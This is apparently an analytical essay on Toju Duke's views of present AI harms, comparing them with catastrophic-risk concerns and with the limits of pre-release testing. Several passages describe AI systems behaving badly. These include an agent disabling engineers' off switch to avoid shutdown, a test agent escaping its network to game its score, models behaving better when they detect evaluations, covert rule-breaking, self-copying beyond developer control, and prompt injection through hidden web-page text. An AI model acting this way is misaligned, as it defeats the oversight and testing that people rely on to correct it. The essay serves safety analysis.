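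PTSD is a clinical diagnosis, so labellers' exposure to toxic material does not establish how many of them develop it. To support Duke's figure, researchers would have to assess a representative sample of labellers. A sample of people seeking treatment or suing an employer would probably overstate the rate, while a survey of current staff could miss people who left because they were ill. Many labellers also see little toxic material. Some of LaMDA's crowdworkers judged whether replies were sensible or interesting, and others checked facts. Duke's concern is reasonable for people who spend their days reading abuse, but her claim about most labellers is unsupported.

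Software can take over some of this work. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models are good at simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Google's guide, however, warns that automatic classifiers may be inaccurate on hate speech because its definition is loose. The disagreement may arise because programs can recognise obvious abuse but have trouble with borderline remarks that depend on context. Google recommends sending uncertain cases to people, which would spare annotators much of the plainest abuse but leave them with the cases that are hardest to judge.

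## Present harms and the risk of catastrophe

On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023). Duke's first book came out about three months later. In a passage quoted by Verdict, she writes, "AI is not 100% evil. It's not out to erase all of humanity".

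### What the remark rules out

Duke denies that AI is malicious. But people who fear losing control of AI mostly do not assume malice. They worry that a very capable system might pursue a goal in ways its developers never intended, and resist being stopped because that would keep it from the goal. Suppose a company gives an AI agent control of its servers and tells it to keep a service running. The agent might disable the engineers' off switch, without any hostility towards them, because a shutdown would interrupt the service. A reader could accept everything Duke writes here and still fear what a more powerful system of this kind might do.

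She was probably not trying to settle that question. In the same passage she goes on to describe AI's benefits, jokingly calls it a "necessary evil" before correcting herself, and urges its safe use. At her Birmingham lecture the same year, she seemed surprised by how many in the audience opposed AI, and she ended by hoping it could be "a friend and not a foe", according to the University of Birmingham. In both places she was reassuring people wary of the technology.

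Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement. She told Fortune (2026) that the odds of human extinction are "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the odds at 10 to 20 per cent. Duke's passage gives no estimate and is compatible with either view.

### Dangers to society as a whole

Duke worries about harm on a large scale. After listing false arrests, wrong predictions of reoffending and false diagnoses, she told Future Medicine that such errors could widen social and economic divisions, divide people politically and concentrate power. The link to inequality is fairly clear, because if facial recognition fails more often on one group, the false arrests and lost jobs add to that group's existing disadvantages.

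She did not explain how AI would concentrate power, but her comments in a February 2026 interview with Valeriya Pilkevich, *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy*, suggest one way it could happen. Duke said that the main providers of AI are large technology companies seeking profit, and that they build it into products such as Windows whether or not customers want it.

She also fears that malicious actors will use language models to spread misinformation and sway elections. The persuasion experiments published since then make this more plausible. At a forum in Almaty in January 2025, where she gave a talk called "AI and Humans: Threat or Benefit", she named the risks of social inequality, privacy breaches, algorithmic bias and "even national security threats", according to Astana Hub. The Astana Times' *Digital Almaty 2025 Explores AI Transformations, Business Growth* reports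 the same four risks. Neither report includes any explanation from her of the national security threats.

By 2026 she had added over-reliance on AI. She told Pilkevich that an MIT study had found that cognition declined by 45 per cent in heavy ChatGPT users, but she did not name the study, so the figure is hard to assess. If people do lose skills this way, they will also become worse at checking what AI systems produce.

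Some of these dangers could be catastrophic, since the collapse of a democracy would harm a whole society. They would also be hard to find with the tests Duke recommends. An annotator would rightly pass a single persuasive message about a tax policy, which is harmless on its own, but one organisation might change the result of an election by sending ten million such messages, each tailored to its reader.

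### Regulation, pauses and superintelligence

Duke has for years called for tighter regulation, according to Verdict. In the 2026 interview she said that laptops must meet certain standards before launch, whereas companies release AI as "a half-baked product". She complained that the EU's AI Act was only partly in force, kept changing and did not cover the whole field. The speakers on her Almaty panel agreed that developers need reliable ways to verify AI systems before mass deployment.

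In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Such a pause would limit what companies may build, unlike standards such as those for laptops, which apply to what they sell. Duke thinks the industry has launched products too hastily, which is a complaint about release rather than development.

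Her interviews with Future Medicine, European Business Magazine and Pilkevich do not mention a pause or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nor do the announcements of her February 2024 podcast for the Foundation for Science and Technology and her February 2025 interview for the electronics distributor element14. DEMM's *Top Tech Voices takes a close look at AI* does list regulation among the topics of the element14 interview. Her interviewers asked mostly about healthcare, business and diversity, so these omissions are poor evidence of what she believes.

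Duke came closest to discussing the risk of catastrophe when she told Pilkevich that generative AI is "uncontrollable" about 70 per cent of the time. She gave no basis for the figure and probably did not mean it literally. She meant that developers cannot dictate a model's outputs or fully explain its falsehoods and flattery. Researchers who fear a loss of control usually mean a worse situation in which people could no longer stop or correct a system.

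She considers agents riskier still and says companies should never give them full autonomy. She warns that an attacker can hide a command in a web page, perhaps in white text on a white background, and an agent that reads the page may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An agent with access to someone's credit cards and address could then disclose them.

### The assumptions behind her approach

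Duke has not set out the assumptions on which her approach to safety depends. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Harm shows in a model's outputs.
2. Testing before release can reveal it.
3. People can then correct it.

In her 2023 interviews, Duke judged a model's safety by its output and treated guardrails as the remedy. In 2026 she argued for acting early on the grounds that nobody can undo the damage once an AI system is released, whereas a shop can recall a faulty product.

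Other parts of the 2026 interview complicate all three assumptions. Duke wants companies to log the websites an agent visits and the decisions it makes, which suggests she doesn't think inspecting its final output is enough. She says developers often learn of a product's risks only after launch, perhaps a year later. She also doubts that they can always correct the problems they find. When Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, Google removed the label because, in her account, it couldn't fix the problem. Google's later attempt to reduce bias in Gemini led to a picture of a Black man as the first pope, which she called a different form of bias.

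### How far testing extends to catastrophic risk

Much of Duke's procedure carries over to catastrophic risk. Instructions for making a biological weapon are a model output, as insults are, so a developer can look for them before release and block them. In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommend testing both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them harmfully. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) piloted tests for dangerous capabilities at Google DeepMind. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself and to reason about itself. The researchers found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.0, which is now long out of date.

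*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) likewise puts bioterrorism and the spread of misinformation in one category, intentional harm. A team that already tests for misinformation has much of the organisation it needs to test for bioterrorism risks, though it would have to hire different experts.

Such tests are most convincing when they measure ability. If skilled testers try hard to get a model's help with a weapon and fail, an amateur will probably fail too. Testing how a model tends to behave is harder, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

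By 2025, models could often tell when they were being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. Given one test and one real example at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

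In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

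A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model fails in a proportion *f* of ordinary conversations, but recognises a proportion *q* of tests and behaves safely in all of those. Testers will then see a failure rate of only

(1 − *q*) × *f*.

A run of 300 tests without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's failure rate under test is below about 1 per cent. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. If it recognises 99 in 100, the true rate could be almost anything, and more tests of the same kind would narrow the range only slowly. Duke's cases do not raise this problem, because nothing suggests that Eliza or Replika behaved better under test.

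Testing an AI agent can also cause harm before the agent is released. For example, an agent being tested on how well it can break into computers could get out of the test network and attack another company's servers to get information about how the test is scored.

In this hypothetical case, the harm would come from an action the agent takes during the test itself, so requiring companies to test before release would not prevent it. The agent would only be trying to get a better score. The case is therefore compatible with Duke's remark that AI is not out to erase humanity, and it shows that the remark offers little reassurance about whether people can control AI.

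The assumption that developers can correct a harm after it occurs is the weakest of the three when the harm is catastrophic. A developer can add a filter after a chatbot insults someone, but only because the developer still controls the chatbot. If a system had copied itself to computers its developer could not reach, there might be no way to retrain it or switch it off.

Duke's advice on agents partly answers these objections. Limits on autonomy restrict an agent's actions whether or not it recognises a test, and a log can reveal harmful actions that its final answer leaves out. Both safeguards depend on the agent being unable to get around them. François and colleagues found that agents' defences against prompt injection were still limited.

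### Whether the two concerns compete

Some researchers who work on present harms think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those harms. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that the March 2023 letter's focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need".

In her interviews, Duke attributes the neglect of present harms to the pursuit of profit, not to fear of extinction. When Pilkevich asked why bias had hardly improved, Duke said that it affects relatively few customers and that fixing it takes investment that will not help a company win the race to build AI. She recalled that Google had turned down a project to collect more representative images because it would have cost over $1 million.

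In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

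This is good evidence against the idea that more public concern about one risk means less about another. It is weaker evidence against Myers West, who was talking about regulation. Legislators have limited time, and a safety team of ten has to decide how many people will test whether a model encourages suicide and how many will test whether it helps with weapons. Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of people who had just read some headlines and did not study how institutions make such choices.

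Some of this work could serve both concerns. François and colleagues describe a divide between responsible AI and trust and safety, the field that protects users of online platforms from harmful people and content. Different terminology and separate organisations keep the two fields from sharing tools. Responsible AI and research on catastrophe could also have tools in common, though the paper does not show that the same divide separates them. For example, a defence that stops a hidden command from making an AI agent reveal a customer's credit card details could also stop a command to attack a power grid.
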